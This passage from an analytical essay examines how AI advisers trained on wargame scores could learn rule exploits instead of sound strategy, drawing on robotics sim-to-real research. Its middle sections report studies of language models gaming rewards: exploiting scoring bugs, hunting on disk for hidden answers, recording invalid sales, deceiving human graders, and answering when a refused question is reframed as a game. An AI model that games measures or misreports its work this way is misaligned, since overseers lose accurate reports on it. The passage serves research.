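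After each round of games, the developers keep the quarter with the highest scores and train the adviser to repeat the advice it gave in them. In the first round, 58 per cent of the attacking games reach the top quarter, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Attacking games make up 23 per cent of those kept. If the adviser copies that mix exactly, 23 per cent of its next recommendations will be attacks.

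| Rounds of training | Share of games with the attack | Average score, compared with always holding | Average real-world value, compared with always holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 23% | +2.3 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 48% | +4.8 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 78% | +7.8 | −6.2 |
| 4 | 94% | +9.4 | −7.5 |
| 5 | 99% | +9.9 | −7.9 |

The developers can see the score, which improves in every round. They have no way of measuring the last column.

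Nobody told the adviser in this example when the game would end, but it could learn to attack on turn eight because the report gave the turn number and attacks on that turn were followed by higher scores. If the developers removed the turn number, the adviser could use the date or the number of reports it had already received. Without any of these clues, it could only learn to attack more or less often on every turn, and attacks on earlier turns would expose the army to a reply.

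Something similar happened to the agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, which was not a language model. Without an extra reward for material advantage, it soon spent most of its time gathering its army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. The researchers then added a reward for having more land, troops and castles than its opponent. They used the logarithm of each ratio, so having twice as much as the opponent raised the reward by the same amount that having half as much lowered it. After that, the agent took fewer unnecessary risks.

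### Why the recommendation still reads well

On turn eight, the trained adviser might write, "The enemy has committed his last reserve and his northern flank is open. Seize the ridge today, before he can reorganise." Both claims about the enemy may be true, and commanders have won real battles by reasoning this way. But the recommendation leaves out who will hold the ridge tomorrow, and a reviewer who knows that the exercise ends today may not think to ask.

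The score depends only on the orders, so it is the same whether the adviser justifies an attack by citing the open flank or by saying that there is no turn nine. A model trained on human writing will probably cite the flank, because that reason is more typical of military documents. Reviewers could strengthen this tendency by rejecting every recommendation that mentions the end of the game, which would leave only attacks with a military justification in the training data.

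An adviser could learn to play the exercise without hiding its reasons, because an explanation can mention the right considerations without having determined the choice. In a version of the board game Othello, one agent in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* described the kind of reasoning about future positions that the game required, but its moves did not reflect a correct comparison of those positions.

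### When a language model decides the outcome

In some exercises a language model also decides what happens. A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in a tabletop exercise during the 2026 academic year, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). The journal criticizes rigid teaching games because they can simplify so much that the scenario becomes detached from reality, and because their rules crowd out the lesson.

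A language-model judge might well reject a plan that sends tanks across impassable ground, which a faulty simulator could allow. But it reads the plan's arguments as well as its orders, so the wording can affect the result. Suppose it gives a river crossing a 50 per cent chance when the plan states only the units, time and place, and 65 per cent when the plan also includes two paragraphs about famous crossings. Those paragraphs would not affect a real crossing, so the extra 15 points come from an exploit. Adding smoke and spare bridging equipment to the plan would have justified a higher chance, since both would help in a real crossing. An adviser trained on the outcomes would learn to add whatever raised its chances, whether equipment or history.

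In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much such rulings vary. He took 378 player actions from nine games about a cybersecurity incident. For each action, a player stated its odds of success and gave arguments for and against, and the adjudicator turned the odds into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator.

When the same language model ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes if it set the target freely, and 3 to 6 per cent if it could only adjust a number from a rulebook. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone had produced, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, so 24 of the reversals must have gone one way and 16 the other. Developers who watched only the success rate would hardly notice that the panel was rewarding different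 actions.

The players followed a script, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could persuade the judge. Random changes in the judge's rulings would average out over many games, so an adviser would learn a lasting habit only if the judge steadily favoured some kind of wording. Epstein cites research that found language-model judges tend to favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves. The preference for their own text could matter if the adviser and the judge were the same model. A player who states his own odds could also simply exaggerate them, which would help if the judge gave the claim some weight.

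Epstein adopts Downes-Martin's view that the adjudicator is "the dominant player" because whoever resolves the moves controls what everyone else sees. On that view, an adviser that trains with a language-model judge can gain by outwitting either the enemy or the judge, and the judge may be easier to outwit. Using human umpires instead would not necessarily help, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites experiments in which language models learned to deceive human graders.

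### Specification gaming by language models

No published study appears to have trained a language-model adviser on exercise scores and then checked its advice against anything outside the exercise. The nearest evidence comes mostly from programming, where researchers can keep a second measure of success. In *SpecBench* (2026), for example, AI agents build complete programs of up to 110,000 lines. They can see one set of tests, while a hidden set represents what the user wanted. The gap between an agent's scores on the two sets shows how far it has satisfied the visible tests without doing the job. An exercise score is like the score on the visible tests, but a wargame has no hidden set to compare it with.

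Language models do exploit visible tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, which evaluates AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by using bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. The models understood what the users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked about it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the private reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One model noticed that the tests only checked what the main function returned, so it wrote "Let's hack" and planned to return success immediately.

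The behaviour has continued in newer models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave them hard programming problems after removing every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly all the models still tried to find it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files where the version-control system stores old versions, and then the whole disk. He calls this a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answer could be found.

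*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers a wider range of tasks. All the models it tested, which newer ones have since replaced, gamed their instructions in most of its eight settings. Two of the settings resemble problems in wargames:

- A programming task included one test that expected a wrong answer, and models wrote code to pass it. This is like building a plan around a wrong number in a combat table.
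- A model had to record sales on the last day of the quarter, when the valid ones would not meet its quota. Some models met it by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. This is like a player who is behind on the last turn.

The study also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average it rose by 301 per cent in the programming settings and by 43 per cent in the others. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming but did not end it, and the researchers note that in practice nobody would know every exploit to forbid. They also mention a 2025 chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues of Palisade Research, which also found specification gaming, but only in one toy setting.

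In these studies, models pursued a measure of success at the expense of the task behind it. The claim that an adviser would do the same with victory points is an inference. Many of the programming cases involve tampering or looking for the answer, but an adviser that can only write recommendations has no access to the scoring code. The test with the wrong answer is a closer parallel, because the model gains by giving exactly the answer that the test marks as correct.

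### Language models in wargames

Experiments with language models in wargames are closer to the subject, but they have not trained the models on the results. Their best-known finding is that the models escalate. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Researchers disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the texts that models learn from, which contain plenty of writing about coercion and deterrence but much less about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives are the cause, because their models went to nuclear war only after Red received an explicit goal.

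The disagreement matters for an adviser because, if League and Dawson are right, a model that behaves sensibly in an open discussion could become reckless once someone gives it victory conditions, even without training on scores. But their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and after so few runs they say they do not know which difference mattered.

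*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has models advise a fictional country, Alpha, that competes with Beta for a resource. The model recommends a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that eliminates Beta and ends the game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The rules leave out the consequences that would deter a launch, such as the reaction of other countries, so an adviser that cared only about winning would have little reason to hold back.

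In a study of whether the language of the prompt changes the advice, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The researchers therefore presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine models answered. An adviser could therefore refuse in a real crisis but recommend a launch in an exercise, and the exercise would then be a misleading guide to its behavior, whatever its score.

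Military projects already draw lessons from simulated results. GhostPlay@Sea is a German project that tests how AI could coordinate crewed and uncrewed vessels and drones. Its partners include arms companies, a university of the German armed forces and a NATO centre. *First test* (Monroy, 2026) reports that in more than 5,000 simulation runs, the AI learned to destroy armed speedboats first and stopped using weapons that had proved ineffective. A purely defensive posture often failed, while an early, coordinated attack greatly increased the success rate.

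Attacking first may be good tactics in a fight between small vessels with powerful weapons. But the US Navy's Global game of 2000 reached a similar conclusion after its designers had removed nearly all political limits, and a simulator that counts only destroyed vessels would also ignore who started the war. If the German simulator has that gap, a staff that consulted it in a crisis would get advice to shoot early, based on 5,000 runs.

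The US Marine Corps scheduled its Mindgame tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. According to *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), Marines and other participants play a digital wargame against an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot, and the best players win prizes. The opponent uses computational game theory. A language model appears only in the after-action review, where players can ask it about their strengths and weaknesses and how to improve their decisions.

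That review tool is effectively an adviser. The announcement doesn't mention training it on the results, but if its makers later judged it by whether players did better in their next match, they would begin to select for advice that raises exercise scores. Researchers could also use the players' questions, the tool's answers and the next match's results to learn whether its advice was about war or about the software.

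### Objections

One objection is that developers do not currently train military advisers on wargames. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that professional games have rarely, if ever, included language models as independent players outside experiments. She adds that good designers care more about the process than about who wins. Developers cannot train an adviser on wargame scores if nobody records them.

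This is a fair description of most professional wargaming today, but it covers only part of the problem. A staff can choose between vendors or revise a prompt without training a model, and even a staff that cares about process will probably notice which adviser's side keeps winning. General-purpose models also have habits from other training. The 43 per cent rise in gaming outside programming occurred in models whose reinforcement learning had included a lot of mathematics and code but, as far as anyone has reported, no wargames. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and report that military organisations have begun using language models to explore the consequences of real decisions. They call for more research into safety and into how the models reach their answers.

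Having officers review the advice before anyone acts on it helps against absurd plans, but less against exploits that look like ordinary tactics. Suppose an adviser produces 100 exploits, of which 80 look odd and 20 look ordinary, and reviewers reject 90 per cent of the odd ones but only 10 per cent of the others. Eight odd exploits and 18 ordinary-looking ones get through. The reviewers have removed about three quarters of the exploits, but the ordinary-looking share has risen from 20 to 69 per cent. If the developers then train the adviser on the plans that passed, it will learn to produce more of the kind that reviewers miss.

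The strongest objection is that a language model's training data includes a great deal about war. It covers armies that outran their supplies and generals who spent their last reserve too soon, and this general training might affect the model's advice more than a few victory points would. League and Dawson's first two games are some evidence for this, since the models stayed out of a war when nobody had given them a goal. When there are only five vendors or 30 prompts to choose from, general training probably does determine most of the model's advice.

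Under heavy training, however, the adviser's knowledge would delay the habit without preventing it. If the adviser in the invented example had known enough to recommend the last-turn attack in only 1 per cent of games at the start, it would still have reached 99 per cent, after eight rounds instead of five. Developers can limit this by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the adviser's behaviour moves away from the original model's. With the standard form of this penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of recommending the attack by *e*^(10/*β*), where 10 is the attack's advantage in points and *β* is the strength of the penalty. At *β* = 10, the attack's share rises only from 1 to 2.7 per cent. At *β* = 2, it rises to 60 per cent. Whether knowledge outweighs the score therefore depends on *β*, which developers choose, usually guided by the exercise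 score.

Knowledge can also help a model find the exploit. A language model's training text on war may include books on how to win wargames, such as Dunnigan's, which advises players to look for the break point in the combat table. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on simple grid games, described in text, whose visible reward left out a hidden safety goal. Without any training on the games, the models earned high visible rewards and failed the hidden goal in several of them. Smaller models trained on the visible reward were already competent enough to go straight to a high-reward strategy, and they settled on it before they had ever tried the safe one.

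## What robots trained in simulation show about the gap

Nobody can fight a war just to test whether advice that scored well in a wargame would work, but robotics researchers can run the equivalent test. They often train a controller (the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands) in a simulator and then run it on the physical robot, where it frequently performs worse. This loss is called the sim-to-real gap, and researchers have worked on it for about three decades.

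Roboticists accept the gap between simulation and reality because trials on a real robot are slow and wear out parts, whereas a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how far the simulator differs from the world and how much worse a given controller performs there. An inaccurate simulator can still produce a good controller, provided the controller doesn't depend on anything the simulator gets wrong.

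### Energy from arithmetic errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that score best and repeats the process.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to learn to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and assumes speeds stay constant during each one. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when a body part moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water on energy created by these errors.

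A simple spring shows why twitching helped. At every step, the basic Euler method multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (*ωh*)², where *ω* is how fast the spring oscillates and *h* is the length of the step. If *ωh* is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step. If the spring oscillates ten times as fast, its energy doubles at every step.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells. The steps were then so long that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them out also drove the robot along. The same fault lets a column of vehicles in a wargame pass a gun between two checks for fire.

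In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Almost at once, he had solutions that scored nearly perfectly by braking so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the simulation could store, and the simulation sometimes recorded it as zero.

The researchers caught all three faults in simulation because the behaviour looked absurd or the scores were too good. The cases therefore show how easily a search finds errors in a simulator, but not how a controller that exploits those errors would perform on a real robot.

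### Right angles on a real robot

In an early experiment, *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested their controllers on a physical robot, the two-wheeled Khepera, which is less than six centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp.

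Real sensors and wheels never respond in exactly the same way twice, so they added random noise to the simulation. They tried no noise, the amount they had measured and twice that amount, with five evolutionary runs for each task at each level. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and judged, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
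|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which kept it going round the simulated arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path, and because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, it hit things.

Too much noise in the simulator caused a less obvious failure. One light-seeking controller used two sensors that were both barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In simulation, the noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough to drive the robot forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

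The scores are subjective, and each average covers only five controllers. Jakobi and colleagues also point out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. Still, the second failure is a warning that a search can exploit the noise developers add to prevent exploits.

### Varying the simulator, fitting it and avoiding its weak spots

In domain randomization, developers choose a range for each uncertain quantity in the simulator, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or the delay before a motor responds, and draw new combinations of values during training. They reward the controller for its average performance across these combinations, so a trick that works at only one value of friction earns little. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea to work that predates deep learning, although the early methods mostly did not change the simulator's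 parameters directly.

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) tested controllers trained in simulation on two machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Controllers trained only with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all ten with the pole. Controllers trained on varied simulators mostly succeeded on the machines without further training.

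Theory also supports the method. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, if the simulators are finite in number or vary smoothly enough, the controller's total loss compared with the best controller for the real environment grows more slowly than the length of the task. Roughly, this is because a controller with memory can work out during a long task which version of the world it is in. The proof assumes that the real environment is one of the simulated versions.

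In another approach, system identification, developers run the robot, record what it does and adjust the simulator's constants until the simulator reproduces the recordings. If the simulator treats a flexible part as rigid, no choice of constants will make it match the recordings. Some researchers then train a neural network on the remaining errors and use it to correct the simulator.

A simulation that fits the recordings well can still be misleading. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block that moves less easily than expected. The block may be heavy or the table may be rough, and the recordings fit both explanations. The difference matters when the robot tries to lift the block.

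Developers can also steer the search away from behaviour that the simulator probably gets wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, call this the transferability approach. Developers test a few controllers on the robot, measure how much each one's behaviour differs from the simulation, and use the results to predict the difference for untested controllers. The search then looks for controllers with a high score and a small predicted difference. For example, one controller might score 100 in simulation with a predicted loss of 40 on the robot, while another scores 80 with a predicted loss of 5. A search that subtracts the predicted loss would choose the second, by 75 to 60.

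### Estimating the simulation optimization bias

Even training on many simulators makes a controller look better than it is, because developers choose it for its score on those particular simulators. Muratore and colleagues call the excess the simulation optimization bias. Let *J*(*θ*) be the average score of controller *θ* over every simulator in the chosen range, and *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) its average over the *n* simulators used in training. The bias is

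E[max *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)] − max *J*(*θ*),

where E means the average over all the sets of simulators that might have come up. It is never negative, for the same reason that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real controller, because that would require knowing the best possible one. Their method, SPOTA, works around this as follows:

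1. Train a candidate controller on a random set of simulators.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference controller on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and noise, and record how far the reference is ahead.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average lead. If it is below a chosen threshold, accept the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

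The comparison favors the references because each is tested in the simulators it was trained in. Their average lead therefore combines the candidate's true shortfall with this bias. Neither can be negative, so a small lead means that both are small, at least if the references are close to the best controllers for their simulators. If the references are poor, a poor candidate can look good. The method also takes a lot of computing, much of it for references that developers never use.

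SPOTA's more serious limitation is that it estimates only how well a controller will do on other simulators from the same range. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the real machine falls within that range. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, the candidate and the references can all exploit the omission, and the references' lead over the candidate will be small.

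### Sim-to-real transfer in 2025 and 2026

Controllers trained in simulation now work on real robots for some very demanding tasks. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross difficult ground, walking humanoids, and drones that have beaten human champions in races. Friction, contact between objects, and materials that bend remain difficult. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that developers can often correct errors in a robot's geometry and joint limits, but that errors in contact and motor response are harder to remove. It also reports that many simulators still use coarse time steps to reduce computation. Cheney's robots exploited time steps of this kind.

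Exploits also persist. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated robots learned to take shortcuts through space that a real robot could not enter, much as tanks crossed impassable ground in TigerClaw. It also cites a finding that less detailed simulators can sometimes produce controllers that transfer better to real robots.

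No single figure describes the size of the gap, because researchers measure different things for different tasks. For a particular simulator, though, they can calculate the sim-to-real correlation, which shows whether controllers that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. If four controllers succeed in 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of simulated trials and in 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of real ones, the correlation is 1. The simulator overestimates each success rate by 20 percentage points but ranks the controllers correctly. Wargame designers would like to know this correlation for their own games.

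### How far the comparison with wargames holds

In both fields, selection favours errors that raise the score, whether they concern friction or artillery.

Training on varied models should also help with some wargame exploits. In the invented combat table, the thirtieth strength point raised an attack's chance of winning from 50 to 83 per cent. If each game instead set that threshold at random between 20 and 30 points, a force of 25 would reach it half the time and win 67 per cent of its attacks on average, the same as with interpolation. Splitting 50 points into 30 and 20 would then be no better than splitting them evenly.

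The comparison is much weaker for testing. A trial with the ball lasted four seconds, so all 40 took less than three minutes of running time. Aljalbout and colleagues include real trials in their standard recipe, followed by corrections to the simulator and more training, but a military staff cannot run trial wars to correct its wargame.

Robot simulators, like wargames, can leave out whole causes as well as contain wrong numbers. Muratore and colleagues suggest that a wrong friction value may explain the failure with the ball. But they found a larger gap for every controller on the cart, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear. Most robot simulators also leave out the way a battery's voltage drops under load. A robot developer who has forgotten the battery will see the arm move too slowly, whereas a staff whose wargame has no trucks may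 not notice anything wrong until the war.

War also differs from robotics because an enemy adapts to a plan. A floor doesn't become more slippery because a robot relies on its grip, but an enemy who notices that Blue always uses the northern road will mine it. One of the simplest remedies in robotics is to move slowly so that errors in the simulator matter less, but this works less well for an army because it gives the enemy time to prepare.

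Roboticists partly address this problem with adversarial training, in which a second program learns to disturb the robot while the robot's controller learns to cope. In a wargame, the second program would play the enemy. It could exploit a predictable plan, but only with moves that the game allows, and it could also learn to exploit flaws in the game. Robotics most resembles war when it involves people. Simulated humans usually follow simple, fixed patterns, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller may take advantage of these patterns.

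### What each remedy would need

SPOTA's comparison is the easiest to borrow because it needs no data from a war. Developers would train one adviser on some versions of an exercise and reference advisers on others, then compare them. This would reveal advice that depends on quirks of a few versions. It would require many versions and a lot of computing, and it would miss any error that all the versions share.

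Domain randomization would need plausible ranges for the game's numbers and, more importantly, versions of the game that model different causal factors. In the earlier example, plan A beat plan B by 12 to 10 only because the game ignored fuel. Varying every weapon's range would not correct that. Including fuel in half the games would put B ahead, with an average score of 9.5 to A's 9, but someone would first have to think of fuel.

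Noise should be based on measurements, such as how long orders take to reach a battalion or how often vehicles break down. Field manoeuvres with real units could provide some of these. If developers guessed and made the enemy too erratic, an adviser might learn to wait for blunders, like the robot that needed noise to move forwards.

Developers can fit a wargame to history, but the records are sparse and often ambiguous. An attack may have failed because the defenders were determined or because the attackers were short of shells, as with the heavy block and the rough table. Developers can borrow a test called offline replay, which feeds a real machine's recorded commands into the simulator and measures how far the simulated motion departs from the real motion. For a wargame, they could replay the orders from a past campaign. If the game's armoured column were two kilometres ahead of the real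 one after the first day and 50 kilometres ahead after the third, they would have reason to look for missing supply rules. They would need the orders of both sides, and the test would be little help in judging a different plan, because the enemy would have responded differently.

The transferability approach is the hardest to apply to wargames because it depends on trials in reality. Field manoeuvres could test whether troops can carry out a plan on time, but success in one place is weak evidence that the plan would work elsewhere. Similarly, Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip, with no simulator to exploit, which worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

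Developers could also test a few plans in a slower, more detailed game and penalise plans similar to those that did much worse there than in the quick game. This would help if the detailed game included the trucks that the quick one left out. But the adviser would then be learning to do well in a second game, and it would not be penalised for plans that relied on a mistake both games shared.

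## Telling a rule exploit from a real strategic insight

When a plan wins an exercise unexpectedly, the staff has to decide whether to correct the game or learn from the plan. An exploit and a real insight look much the same at that point, because both score well, break with normal practice and are likely to draw objections from experienced officers. If the staff adopts an exploit, its plan will disappoint in war, but rejecting a real insight leaves it for the enemy to find. Japanese planners apparently ignored a question about an American ambush at Midway, and Japan lost four carriers to one.

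The usual example of experts misjudging a good move is AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though strong players would normally have chosen the third or fourth. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and lost the game.

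Go doesn't represent anything outside itself, so people who doubted Move 37 could have been right only if it was a bad move in Go. Stronger players and better programs could settle that by playing on from the same position. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a program can find winning moves that experts overlook, but it is no evidence that a winning move in a wargame would work in a war.

### A battalion in the marsh

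Six tests can help a staff tell an exploit from a real insight, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort. Each can produce false alarms, in which a real insight looks like an exploit, and misses, in which an exploit passes for an insight.

Suppose Blue has to capture a town across a river. The usual plan, an attack over the bridge, wins 45 per cent of games. An AI adviser instead proposes sending an infantry battalion by night through six kilometres of marsh, which every officer on the staff had thought impassable, to come out behind Red's guns. This plan wins 80 per cent of games.

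The easiest test is to try to explain the win without mentioning the game. Rubel recommends a method from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wanted critics of a campaign to establish the facts, trace effects back to their causes and then evaluate the means. Clausewitz accepted that some causes in a real war can't be found by analysis, and that the critic must at some point rely on the outcome. Rubel does not extend this allowance to wargames, where a result nobody can explain may be due only to the dice.

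The marsh plan passes this test easily. Red watches the bridge because he believes the marsh is impassable, so a battalion that gets through it can surprise his gunners. But the test often misses exploits, because a fluent adviser can supply a good explanation for almost any plan. It also raises false alarms when a plan works for reasons that nobody has yet put into words, as with move 37, which many professionals could not have explained on the day it was played.

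### Finding the rule and changing it

Next, the staff reads the game's log and switches off one suspect feature at a time to find the rules or numbers that the win depends on. The marsh plan depends first on infantry crossing marsh at one kilometre an hour, which means the battalion needs six hours of a ten-hour night. It also depends on the game hiding units in marsh completely, as it does in forest.

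Finding such a rule does not by itself show that a plan is an exploit, since every win in a game depends on some rule. The search can also miss an exploit when either of two rules is enough to make it work. If one rule hides the battalion in the marsh and another stops Red's guns from firing at night, switching off either one alone leaves the battalion safe, so neither appears to matter. A missing rule is even harder to find, because something the game never tracked, such as fuel, does not appear in the log.

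The third test is to change the suspect numbers within their plausible ranges and play again. Suppose the staff thinks the crossing could take six to 12 hours, and that Red has up to a 10 per cent chance of noticing the battalion each hour. Blue wins 80 per cent of the time if the battalion arrives unseen before dawn, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise.

| Hours to cross | Never noticed | 5% chance per hour | 10% chance per hour |
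|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 64% | 52% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 46% |
| 10 | 80% | 56% | 41% |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The marsh plan beats the bridge attack in most of the table, so its lead doesn't depend on one favourable number. But with a crossing of eight hours and a 5 per cent chance per hour of being noticed, it leads by 15 percentage points instead of 35. If those figures are right, 20 points of the original lead came from exploiting the rules. In the bottom row, however, the battalion is still in the marsh at dawn, which puts it in serious trouble even if Red's sentries didn't notice it during the night.

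The staff will reject good plans because of conditions that would never occur if the ranges are too wide, and will miss exploits if they are too narrow. A range that was too narrow could easily have been chosen for the outdated program that gave Blue's night attacks 25 per cent effectiveness. An analyst who thought that figure roughly right might have tried everything from 20 to 30 per cent. If the true figure was 60, no replay would have come close to it, and the results would have made the old figure look reliable.

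### A second model

A fourth test is to play the plan in a simulator that another team built with its own terrain data and observation rules. Suppose the marsh plan wins 55 per cent of games there and the bridge attack wins 42. That 13-point lead is close to the 15 from the table, which is some evidence that the plan isn't just exploiting the original game's rules.

A plan's success in a second model is more encouraging if the two models are independent. If one model in ten has an error that favours the plan, two independent models will both have such an error in only one case in a hundred. But if the error is in marsh data that the second team copied from the first, both models will have it in one case in ten, and the second model adds no evidence.

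Rubel gives a real example of false confirmation. A large military organisation once combined the results of many wargames and gave more weight to findings that came up often. Its system mainly recorded comments by senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts repeatedly. An expert with a favourite idea could raise it in every game, and the system would count each mention as a new confirmation.

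A fault in the second model can also cause a false alarm. If its map divides terrain into "open" and "closed" and lists all marsh as closed, the battalion will never set out. The staff would then learn from the disagreement only that one designer had considered whether a battalion could cross marsh and the other had not.

### An enemy who knows about the plan

The fifth test gives Red a chance to respond. If the staff tells him exactly when and where the battalion will arrive, he will probably defeat it, but the same would be true of nearly every surprise attack in history, so the test would often mistake real insights for exploits. It is fairer to tell Red only that the marsh is passable and let him decide how to respond.

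Suppose he can move a machine-gun company from the bridge to the far edge of the marsh. Using 60 per cent as the marsh plan's real chance against an unprepared enemy, Blue's chances are now as follows:

| Blue's attack | Red stays at the bridge | Red guards the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Through the marsh | 60% | 30% |
| Over the bridge | 45% | 55% |

If Blue always chose the marsh, Red would always guard it. Blue does best by choosing the marsh a quarter of the time and the bridge otherwise, which gives him a 48.75 per cent chance of success whatever Red does (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 45, or 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 55). Against an enemy who knows about the marsh, the adviser's discovery raises Blue's chance by about four percentage points. It is still a real insight, because it forces Red to guard two places, but a modest one unless Red remains as sure as Blue's officers were that nobody could cross the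 marsh.

This test misses any exploit that Red has no way to counter within the game. Eurisko's second opponent in 1981 knew what he was facing, did some calculations and resigned. A plan that survives every reply may be very good, or it may depend on a rule that no reply can counter, so a staff should be more suspicious of a plan that seems unbeatable.

### Evidence from outside the game

The last test is to try part of the plan in the field, which is the most expensive test but the only one that doesn't rely on a model. For the marsh plan, the staff could send a fully equipped company through a similar marsh at night while another unit watches for it. Suppose the company makes four crossings of about nine hours each, and the watchers spot it once.

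The trial is good evidence on speed, since all four crossings finished before dawn, but much weaker evidence on detection. One sighting in four crossings gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 81 per cent for the true detection rate. Also, nobody shot at the company, and the watchers knew there was something to watch for.

History can supplement such a trial. In the summer of 1944, Soviet troops laid log roads through Belarusian swamps and brought tanks through ground where the Germans did not expect them. But successful crossings are easier to find than failed ones, because armies that sank or turned back left fewer famous stories. A recorded failure can be equally misleading if that army had worse maps or a wetter spring than the one in the game.

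By the end, the staff would have good reason to keep the marsh plan as an option, but not to believe the 80 per cent figure. Such mixed results are probably common, because a plan can rely on both a sound idea and a generous rule. The staff has to assess the two separately.

### The verdict on Eurisko's fleet

Much of Eurisko's 1981 fleet fails at the first step. Nobody can explain why a ship that needs 99 people should carry exactly 101 without mentioning the rule that cut a damaged crew to the next lower power of ten, which left 100 after the first hit. If each hit had instead killed a tenth of the crew, the first would have left about 91, too few to fight the ship.

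The unhittable craft does slightly better, because a small, agile vessel might well survive where others don't. But it fails the third test, because the 1982 ban on repairs in effect changed the suspect rule and the craft then lost nearly all its value.

The 75 slow, armoured ships are harder to judge. A respectable military argument for them is that a huge gun uses up a shot on a small ship just as it does on a large one, so a fleet of many ships wastes much of the enemy's firepower. The runner-up brought a similar fleet, but this is weak support because that player was designing for the same rules. Eurisko's fast, unarmoured fleet of 1982 suggests that the heavy armour depended on the earlier rules. Confirming this would require replaying the 1981 fleet under the 1982 rules, and there is no report that anyone did.

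There can be no field evidence, because *Traveller* simulates a war between imaginary spaceships. The fleet won mostly by exploiting the rules, as Lenat himself thought. The argument for many small ships may be worth testing in a proper naval model, but the tournament results are almost no evidence for it.

### Small boats in the Gulf

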